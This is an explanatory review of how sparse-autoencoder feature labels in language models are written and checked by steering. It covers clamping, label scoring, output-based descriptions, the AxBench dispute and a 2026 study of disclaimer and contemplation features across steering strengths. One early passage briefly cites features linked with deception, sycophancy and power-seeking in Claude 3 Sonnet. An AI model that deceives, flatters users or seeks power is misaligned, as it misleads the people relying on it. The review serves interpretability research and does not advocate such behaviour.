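# Limits of steering one feature at a time as a test of sparse-autoencoder feature labels in language models

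## How SAE features are found, labelled and checked by steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal state of a language model into parts, called features, that a person can hope to name. Researchers give each feature a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", usually after reading the passages on which the feature is most active. They check the label by steering, which means switching the feature on artificially while the model writes, and seeing whether the text changes in a way that fits the label.

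The labels matter because people want to act on them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that they connected with deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and security holes in code. Anyone who hopes to suppress such a feature needs a label that correctly describes how it affects the model's output, and describing only the text that activates it is not enough.

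### From internal state to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to its values. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the vector has 2,048 numbers. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the residual stream after the last layer.

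A reader can learn very little from any one of these numbers. The theory behind SAEs is that models represent concepts as directions, meaning particular patterns across the whole list, and that a concept is present to the degree that the state points in its direction. A model needs far more concepts than it has numbers, so it uses directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Templeton and colleagues, who build on this theory, call it useful in practice but concede that it "still isn't that tested".

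An SAE takes the residual stream x at one token and handles it in two stages. The encoder computes an activation for every feature in the SAE's dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The SAE learns eᵢ and bᵢ for each feature i during training. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the state as a sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

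Here b is a constant and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. Training brings x̂ closer to x while penalising total activation, which leaves most features at zero on any given token. The SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen Team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026) achieve this sparsity more directly, by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

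The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had a dictionary of about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the dictionary may miss as much as a third of what the model is doing at that layer.

A feature has an activation, which depends on the text, and a decoder direction, which is fixed. Labels are normally based on the activation, while steering uses the direction. SAE training doesn't consider what the model goes on to write, so it can't guarantee that a label based on the activation will also describe the effect of steering. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a feature could in theory capture structure in the training text and have no bearing on how the network works. The paper also noted that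 because a feature's effects on output aren't used to train the SAE, they can serve as an independent check on it.

### The steering formula

In its simplest form, steering replaces the residual stream h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + c·ŵ

where ŵ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one, and c is the steering strength. The later layers carry on from h′ as if nothing had happened. A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c suppresses it.

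Suppressing a feature with a negative steering strength does more than switch it off. Switching it off removes the feature's activation on each token, which is zero on most tokens. A strength of −500 subtracts the same vector at every token, even where the feature was inactive. Because activations are never negative, this can push the model's state to a place that no activation of the feature could have produced.

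Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares it with simple addition. Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a target value a, normally a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The new state is h′ = h + (a − f(h))·d. When the feature is inactive, f(h) is zero, so clamping is the same as adding a fixed multiple of the direction d. The more active the feature already is, the less clamping adds.

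### How the protocol took shape

To establish a feature's label, researchers usually read the contexts that activate it most strongly and write a description. They then steer with that feature alone, at one strength that seems reasonable, and look for the described effect.

The labelling step predates the current interest in SAEs. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to neurons, the individual computing units inside a network. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and then scored it. Most explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's summary of the work acknowledged that even a good score leaves out what a neuron does next, because the method explains the neuron only by the text that activates it. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops would have the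 same top-activating contexts whether it prepared the model for a capital letter or kept count of sentences.

Bricken and colleagues wrote that, in a good decomposition, a feature's downstream effects should be consistent with the interpretation its activations suggest. Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script in a very small one-layer model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. To test the feature's effect, they prompted the model with the numbers from one to ten, held the feature at its highest observed value, and found that the continuations fitted the label.

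Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model. For each feature, they showed examples drawn from the 20 texts that activated it most, and tried to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

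Steering results persuaded people because the researchers had labelled the features using only text in which the features were active, then intervened on text in which they were inactive. There was no obvious reason for the steered output to match the label unless the label had captured something real. Templeton and colleagues called the steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations line up with how the model uses its features, and noted in an appendix that dataset examples cannot establish a causal link without such a test.

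Tan, He and colleagues (2026) still use this protocol in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They asked AI agents to find the feature for a given concept among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, one of Google's open models. The agents could study only activations. The benchmark then steered the model with the submitted feature alone, at a single strength calibrated on five spare prompts, and compared the result with unsteered text and with steering of equal size in a random direction. The random-direction comparison is a welcome addition to the older practice. The scores also suggest that the steering step is worth having, since the best agents reached 92.91 out of 100 for picking out the concept's texts but 31.47 for steering.

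### What a successful run takes for granted

A successful steering run shows only that pushing one feature alone, by a particular amount and on particular prompts, moved the output in the direction of the label. To conclude that the label describes what the feature does, one has to assume that the result would hold for other strengths, combinations of features and prompts.

If a feature's effect simply grew with the steering strength c, researchers could test it at whichever strength made the effect easiest to see. This is nearly true in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, because features there act almost linearly on the scores from which the model computes its next token. For larger models, they had only heuristic reasons to expect bigger activations to have bigger effects, and no "watertight argument" except when the activations are small enough. But steering usually involves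 large activations, and Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features to values outside the range seen in the SAE's training data before anything interesting happened. The case for extrapolating from one strength to another is therefore weakest at the strengths researchers use.

Steering one feature alone also assumes that its role can be seen without considering the others. The decoder's reconstruction is a sum of separate terms, but the later layers are nonlinear, so what they do with one term can depend on which others are present. Features also overlap in function. Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", and that a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Where one feature can replace another, suppressing either one alone may change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that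 neither matters.

Published steering demonstrations tend to show only a handful of prompts, so readers have to assume that the feature would behave the same way on others. Early work gives a reason to doubt this. Templeton and colleagues suppressed a code-error feature on a Python session containing a bug, and the model printed the output that correct code would have produced. When they added another input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the faulty function instead. They described this behaviour as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

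Nobody in this literature defends these assumptions as general truths, and the better studies do more than the basic protocol requires. Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error feature in both directions and said that the field lacks rigorous methods for judging whether features capture what a model computes. People rely on the assumptions later, when a label that has passed one steering run goes into a database and others treat it as checked.

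### The central study and its grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested these assumptions directly in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, which they posted in May 2026 and later revised and retitled. They treat the standard check, which steers one feature at one typical strength, as one cell in a grid. The rows of the grid are steering conditions: one feature alone, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs the residual stream by the same amount. The columns are steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ask whether results from the other cells would have changed the label.

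It uses three models, all small by current standards.

| Model | Source of SAE | Layer | Features | SAE trained on | Average length of residual stream | Main range of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen-Scope | 20 | 32,000 | base model | 1,577 | ±1000 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma Scope | 20 | 16,000 | base model | 772 | ±400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Goodfire | 19 | 65,000 | the same model | 35 | ±10 |

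The ranges differ because strength has no common unit. A push of 10 is more than a quarter of the average length of Llama's residual stream but well under a hundredth of Qwen's. The column on training also matters, because the SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on base models, which are trained only to predict text, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered versions trained further to act as assistants. Those SAEs may therefore not fit perfectly. Only Llama's SAE was trained on the model it is applied to, so Llama is the fairest test of any result that this mismatch might explain.

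Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied how small assistants talk when asked about themselves. They collected answers to 20 introspective prompts and 20 procedural ones, with 100 answers per prompt for Qwen and Gemma and 50 for Llama. Qwen's introspective answers repeatedly used a few nouns, including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning". They then ranked the SAE's features by how much more active each was on introspective answers containing such words than on the other introspective answers and on the procedural ones.

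Three of the top-ranked Qwen features recur throughout the study. The philosophy feature (#29108), which ranked first, is labelled "philosophy-of-mind". The disclaimer feature (#26221) is labelled "AI self-disclaimer", after answers that open by denying personal thoughts or emotions, and the wonder feature (#4405) is labelled "wonder/cosmos". The labels are based on answers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had collected, whereas large labelling projects draw on a broad body of text. They acknowledge this difference and leave open whether using a broader body of text would have produced better labels, which limits the scope of their criticism.

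Most of the steering used six prompts. Three are introspective requests for a question that fascinates the model, a subject it enjoys thinking about and a topic it wishes it understood better. The other three are procedural requests for a tomato soup recipe, an account of how a car engine works and the steps for changing a flat tyre. A feature that concerned only the model's talk about itself should not affect the procedural answers, so these prompts show when steering has affected unrelated tasks or damaged the model's writing. The steering acts at every token position, from the formatting around the user's question to the last word of the reply.

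## What a label from top-activating contexts establishes

A feature's label can describe the text that activates the feature or the feature's effect on the model's output, and these can be quite different. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but a researcher who read only the top-activating contexts would probably write a label about finance.

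That label would work well for finding business text, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what turning up the feature does.

### How researchers write and score labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the labelling procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and had a language model write a short description. They then gave a model the description and other passages, and asked it to predict where the feature would be active.

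In simulation, the older method, a model uses the label to estimate the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, the model only judges whether the feature activates in each passage. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature activates on those tokens. The pipeline's labels typically scored around 0.75 on detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random.

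All of these scores concern a feature's activation and leave out the effects of that activation, as OpenAI acknowledged of its neuron scores. People who use the label add the claim about output themselves, because short phrases are ambiguous. "AI self-disclaimer" could mean that the feature responds to disclaimers or that it produces them, and someone who finds the phrase in a database is likely to assume both.

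The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's strongest activations with labels written from its whole range of activations. The top-only labels were more concise and better at ruling out text on which the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the passages on which it was weakly active. Overall, they scored slightly lower, with a median fuzzing score of 0.73 against 0.77. Sampling from the whole range sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful.

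The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with a statistic that is 1 when features keep their scores exactly and about 0 when the scores are no more consistent than chance. When they drew a new random set of passages from the same corpus, consistency for simulation was −0.02 on one model and −0.05 on the other. Detection was the most stable method overall, but its consistency under the same change was only 0.18 and 0.07. Rewording the labels reduced consistency much less.

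Average scores across all features held fairly steady, so the problem is easy to miss. The labels also stayed similar in meaning when their scores changed a lot, so a label may be more accurate than its score suggests. But a high score from a single sample of passages is weak evidence that a particular label correctly describes even what activates the feature.

### Testing the same labels by intervention

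In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 high-scoring explanations (at least 0.8) that OpenAI had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test sentences that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the test sentences on which the neurons were active.

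Huang and colleagues explain why labels with such high scores did so badly, using the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", and a random passage will very rarely contain "2001". The label therefore gets a near-perfect score almost every time, even though it is wrong about "2001".

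They then tested whether the labels identified neurons that mattered for the model's answers. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a set of neurons carries the year, replacing their activations with those from the same prompt with "2000" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks included unit conversion, verb tense and naming capital cities. On most of them, neurons chosen for their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The exception was neurons labelled as responding to numbers, which did somewhat better.

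This result does not necessarily apply to SAEs. Huang and colleagues never found a task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as predicted, and researchers built SAEs largely because neurons are poor units of analysis. The study also found that neurons picked by measuring their responses to the relevant words in the test prompts had far larger effects than neurons picked by label. This suggests that activations did carry information about causal effects, but the written explanations left much of it out.

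Paulo and colleagues brought intervention into the scoring of SAE features. Their method, intervention scoring, starts from prompts cut off at the first token on which the feature is active. They steer the model from that point, let it write up to eight tokens, and measure how much more probable the label becomes to a second model that has read the result:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | unsteered text)]

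They also tune the steering strength for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities shift by a fixed amount. Otherwise, a feature could score well just because the steering was so strong that the model repeated one word, which is easy to describe.

Paulo and colleagues gave each feature two labels. They wrote one from activating passages and scored it by fuzzing, and wrote the other from the tokens that steering made more likely and scored it by intervention. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average. Features that are easy to describe by their inputs therefore tend to be slightly harder to describe by their effects. One feature, for example, makes the model write words connected with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Because the two scores apply to different labels,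 the correlation is not evidence that good activation labels are bad at predicting effects.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the more direct comparison by giving the same label an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model with the labelled feature and with two random ones. A judge model then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

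They also wrote output-based descriptions from two sources. For the first, they multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores, and listed the tokens that the direction promotes or suppresses. This takes a single calculation and no input text. For the second, they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. A language model then turned each list into a label.

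On residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, labels from activating passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the two kinds of output-based label. Labels from activating passages did better than output-based labels on the input test, and labels that drew on all three kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

The 49.2% is well above the third expected from guessing, so labels from activating passages do carry some information about output. But if the judge guesses whenever a label is no help, only about a quarter of the labels are informative. By the same calculation, the figure for the better output-based labels is about 35%, which is hardly a solution. The test may also favour them a little, since it is easy to match a list of promoted tokens with text full of those tokens.

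Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels from top-activating contexts with output-based labels by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%. For another 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the other label, and for the remaining 23%, the labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. They considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

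### Input scores and output scores

A label can describe very accurately when a feature activates, even if the feature is nearly useless for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduces two scores to identify such features, both based on the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most promotes.

The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

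P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. A score near 1 means that steering makes one of the listed tokens almost certain to come next.

One example is a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 that is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering has no obvious effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to represent the word the model has just read. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

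Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They report that features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. They don't give a percentage, but most features in their plot lie close to one of the axes. High input scores are typical in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between tend to score low on both.

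The input score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes, so a low score doesn't mean that the feature's activation label is wrong. A feature that reliably detects questions and promotes answers would score low even with a perfect label. The results do show that the tokens that activate a feature are rarely the ones it promotes.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Steered continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens before selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 when only features with output scores of at least 0.9 were kept. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. Some improvement was inevitable, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list. A fairer test needs a separate way to judge whether the steering worked.

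### The dispute over steering with SAEs

*AxBench* uses a language model as the judge, and SAEs scored poorly. The benchmark tests how well each method can make a model write about 500 concepts, taken from an SAE's feature labels, while the model follows an unrelated instruction. According to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), the judge gives each text three marks from 0 to 2, for whether the concept appears, whether the text answers the instruction, and how well it reads. The final score is the harmonic mean of these marks, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

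The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B-it. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who repeated the SAE test and then removed features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added weight matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from examples of the concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
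| Difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original *AxBench* figures. Compared with their own run without selection, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Their scores without selection were much higher than the *AxBench* figures, and they suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. At layer 31, that unexplained difference is larger than the gain from selection.

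The comparison also favors SAEs, because removing a feature removes its concept from the SAE average. That average then covers only the concepts the SAE features handle best, while the averages for the other methods cover all of them. The comparison is good evidence that researchers can use output scores to decide which features to trust, but weaker evidence that SAEs have caught up with LoRA.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a stronger claim for SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They found that SAE features came close to the LoRA reference once a supervised procedure had selected and labelled them. Even when they used only the procedure's interpretability parts, the selected features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels.

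The dispute over whether SAEs are any good bears at least as much on their labels. *AxBench* tested whether steering with each SAE feature produced the concept in its label. A poor score could mean that the SAE had no useful direction for the concept, or that it had one under a different label. If better selection and labelling bring SAE features close to LoRA, then much of the failure was due to the labels. SAEs still don't look especially good, because much of their appeal was that they needed no labelled examples, and the rebuttal's best result depends on supervision. Prompting for the concept also scores far above LoRA.

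### Labels that cover part of a feature's concept

Some labels are wrong because of how the SAE divides concepts among its features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. A label that was right for the broad feature fits each narrow one only loosely.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words beginning with "s" and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but training penalises activity. The SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the "begins with s" direction to the snake feature's decoder direction and leaving the general feature at zero on "snake". The general feature is then active on words beginning with "s" except "snake", and its label would not reveal this exception. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Chanin and colleagues on both effects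 as a reason a feature can silently fail on part of its concept.

Top-activating contexts cannot reveal such a gap, because they contain only text on which the feature is active. Random inactive passages are unlikely to reveal it either, because they rarely contain text that fits the label, just as they rarely contain "2001" in the example from Huang and colleagues. To find the gap, a researcher has to write text that fits the label and look for places where the feature is inactive. The gap that Bricken and colleagues found in their Arabic feature at the prefix "al-" looks like an example.

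Absorption also affects steering. Suppressing the general feature in the example leaves part of its direction in the snake feature, so the behaviour may continue and make the general feature's label look wrong. Amplifying the snake feature may encourage other words that begin with "s", which would be unexpected given its label.

There may be no dictionary size that fixes this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite Leask and colleagues, who found no set of basic features that stays the same as the dictionary grows. Steering experiments also provide evidence that useful directions are spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a classifier trained to recognise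 the behaviour steer about equally well, so keeping only the top scorers can leave out useful features. In such cases, an accurate label on one feature can still make that feature look more special than it is.

### Relabelling the disclaimer feature

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to show directly that steering reveals something missing from their original label. They gave two independent runs of Claude Opus 4.7 the four ordinary answers on which the disclaimer feature was most active, and asked for a description of 5 to 15 words. Two more runs received twelve answers that Qwen had written with the feature amplified at c = +500. The instructions were identical and gave no hint of which answers were steered.

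For the ordinary answers, one run produced the label "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose", and the other produced a very similar one. For the steered answers, both runs produced "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider the steered-answer label strictly more informative about the feature's causal role, because it describes the reflective style spreading to unrelated subjects.

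However, the comparison isn't fair. The ordinary answers all came from introspective prompts, while the steered answers came from the six main prompts, half of which are procedural. Nobody who had seen only answers about the self could have written "any topic". There were also three times as many steered answers as ordinary ones. A better test would use the same prompts and the same number of answers for both. The identical wording is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it came from two runs of one model on the same twelve texts.

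Neither run of the test on the ordinary answers produced the label "AI self-disclaimer", although two of the four answers opened with disclaimers. The central study uses this feature as its main example on Qwen of a label that steering contradicts. Amplifying the feature makes disclaimers rarer and produces a contemplative voice, which would have been much less surprising to a researcher who had started with the label "introspective self-reflection". Some of the conflict between label and steering may therefore come from the choice of label, and a different labeller following the same procedure might have avoided it.

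The disclaimer feature's label also came from the study's own prompts rather than a broad corpus, which further limits the criticism. Almost every available passage was an assistant talking about itself, and none came from sources such as philosophical essays or diaries. If the feature is strongly active on such writing, the usual procedure of labeling from a broad corpus might well have produced a label about contemplation before anyone steered the model. Until someone tests this, the example is evidence against labels drawn from a narrow set of answers, but only provisional evidence against labels drawn from a broad corpus.

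## How the response changes with steering strength

A researcher who tested the disclaimer feature at only one strength could conclude that its label is right, wrong or barely relevant, depending on the strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Qwen eight questions about what it is, including "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at five strengths. They counted an answer as containing a disclaimer if it matched any of ten patterns, such as "as an AI" or "I don't have feelings". They also counted answers that used any of eight philosophical nouns.

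| Steering strength (96 answers each) | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers with a philosophical noun | 8.3% | 56.2% | 88.5% | 61.5% | 1.0% |

At a steering strength of −1000, suppressing the feature almost eliminates disclaimers, as the label predicts. At −500, the rate falls by only 15 points, which might suggest that the feature is weak. At +500, amplifying the feature removes more than half of the disclaimers, although the label predicts that it should add some or at least not remove any. The model also writes in a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection" when asked whether it is sentient. Introspective expressions rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words, though most answers at this strength also repeat phrases.

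The disclaimer rate also rose and then fell on eight introspective prompts that had played no part in choosing the features, such as "What sits with you?". It was 0, 8, 23, 2 and 0% at the same five strengths. The peak is much lower because these prompts rarely draw a disclaimer in the first place.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that disclaimers and contemplation are two surface forms of one direction, and that the label describes only the form found in ordinary text. The sweep shows that the label is a poor guide to the effect of strong amplification, but it doesn't test mild amplification, since it has no measurements between 0 and +500. Disclaimers could peak anywhere between −500 and +500, so steering at +100 might well make them more common, as the label would lead one to expect.

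### How a constant effect can produce a peak

A direction can produce a curve like the disclaimer curve even if its effect never changes, so the curve doesn't show that the direction means different things at low and high strengths.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. As an illustration, suppose the model has only three possible outputs. A plain reply has a logit of 0, a disclaimer has a logit of c, and a contemplative reply has a logit of 2c − 4, where c is the steering strength. The probability of a disclaimer is then

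P(disclaimer) = eᶜ / (1 + eᶜ + e²ᶜ⁻⁴)

| c | Plain reply | Disclaimer | Contemplative reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Each unit of steering adds 1 to the disclaimer's logit and 2 to the contemplative reply's logit. Disclaimers become more likely at first because they gain on plain replies, which have most of the remaining probability. After c = 2, disclaimers become less likely even though steering still raises their logit, because contemplative replies started far behind but gain twice as fast.

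If an output's probability rises and then falls as the steering strength c increases, that is not evidence against the direction having exactly linear effects on the logits. The probability rises as long as the output's logit grows faster than the average rate across all outputs, weighted by their probabilities. That average rate can only go up as c increases, so a single output's probability can have at most one peak. A dip followed by a recovery would be harder to explain this way, but it would not be decisive for a behaviour like "disclaimer", which covers many outputs whose logits grow at different rates.

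The sweep in the table cannot distinguish this kind of competition from a real change in what the direction does, but measuring logits could. If competition is enough to explain the results, the gap between the logits of a typical disclaimer token and a typical contemplative token should change linearly as c increases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured finished answers, not logits, so their results do not test this prediction.

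### Normalisation, later layers and feedback

In real models, the logits themselves can also respond nonlinearly to steering strength, for several reasons. The simplest is that each layer normalises the residual stream vector to a roughly standard length before using it. With stronger steering, the added vector makes up more of that length, and everything else the model had represented at that token shrinks.

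On the words of Qwen's answers, the residual stream has an average length of about 840. If the steering direction is at right angles to a state of that length, then after rescaling the original state keeps 86% of its former size at c = 500 and 64% at c = 1000. These are very close to what Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured for the philosophy feature. The cosine between the steered and unsteered states, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.86 at +500 and 0.65 at +1000. The direction's own share goes from 51% at c = 500 to 77% at c = 1000, so doubling the strength increases that share by only half. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because vectors at right angles combine by their squares.)

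This can make a logit rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. Suppose the original state and the steering direction both raise an output's logit. With stronger steering, the direction's contribution levels off while the original state's contribution keeps shrinking, so the logit can peak and then decline. A disclaimer probably depends on much of the original state, including the information that the user has asked about the model. Strong steering in almost any direction would weaken that information.

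The later layers make the response more nonlinear. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so a push at layer 20 passes through eight more before it affects the output. Units in those layers can fail to respond to a small push but respond sharply to a larger one. The philosophy feature shows this kind of threshold on the recipe, engine and tyre prompts. At +250, one of 45 answers contained a philosophical noun, and at +500 none did. At +1000, 53% of recipes, 67% of engine explanations and 73% of tyre instructions contained one. A researcher who stopped at +500 would have concluded that the feature has no effect on procedural text.

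Each token the model generates becomes part of its input for the next. If steering slightly raises the chance that an answer opens with contemplation, that opening makes more contemplation likely, and the whole answer can end up different. As a result, a gradual change in token probabilities looks sudden when measured by counting whole answers.

### The sweep on Gemma

The disclaimer feature is an awkward main example because so much of its steered text is repetitive. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen regard feature #3997 in Gemma-2-2B-it, labeled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison", as the clean case. They steered it at seven strengths on the three introspective prompts, with 36 answers at each strength. Suppressing it produced what they call a "we-voice". An answer has this voice if its first three sentences contain at least two words like "we" or "our", and more of them than words like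 "I" or "my".

| Steering strength | Disclaimer | We-voice | Flagged as broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% (repetitive) | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

At a steering strength of −200, the model writes in the first person plural, which would be hard to predict from the feature's label. When asked to pick a subject it enjoys, it begins, "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text at this strength is about as varied as unsteered text.

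It is less clear that this is a mode switch, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen define as a response that changes direction while the text stays coherent. Between −200 and +200, where the text is mostly coherent, the disclaimer and we-voice curves are both monotonic. As c increases, the disclaimer rate rises or stays level, as the label predicts, and the we-voice rate falls. The disclaimer rate drops only at +400, where the text has become strongly repetitive.

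The claim that the we-voice replaces the disclaimer is also too strong. At −200, every answer has the we-voice, and 61.1% still contain a disclaimer. Some of the fall in disclaimers may come from the counting method, because at least one of the patterns matches "I don't have feelings" and could miss the same denial made with "we".

The Gemma sweep therefore supports a narrower criticism of single-strength testing. Amplifying the feature by 100 or 200 leaves the disclaimer rate at 97.2%, where it has almost no room to rise, so those tests would not show whether the label was right. Suppressing it by 200 seems to confirm the label if the researcher counts only disclaimers, but reading the answers shows something the count misses. The sign of the steering and the choice of what to count both matter here, perhaps more than the exact strength.

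Llama is a better example of a response that rises and then falls while the text stays readable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Llama's top-ranked feature, #38565, and collected 60 answers at each strength. Disclaimers appeared in 0% of answers at −10, 38.3% at 0 and 13.3% at +10. The answers at +10 were at least as varied as the unsteered ones. A mismatch between SAE and model might explain the Qwen or Gemma results, but it can't explain this one. But the feature's label is "encyclopedic AI-capabilities", so a fall in disclaimers doesn't contradict it.

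### A monotonic feature

Not every feature behaves like this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used Qwen feature #22082, labelled "humans creating art", as a comparison. Across all six main prompts, with 72 answers per strength, the share of answers with a philosophical noun was 0% at −1000, 9.7% at −500, 50.0% at 0, 98.6% at +500 and 91.7% at +1000. They attribute the small drop at +1000 to the 5.6% of answers that had broken down at that strength.

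For this feature, tests at −500 and +500 would agree. An automatic rule applied to the 50 top-ranked Qwen features classified 38 as monotonic or flat. The rule tracked only words typical of each feature's own top answers, so it could miss other changes, but the result suggests that testing at a single strength often shows the correct direction of the effect.

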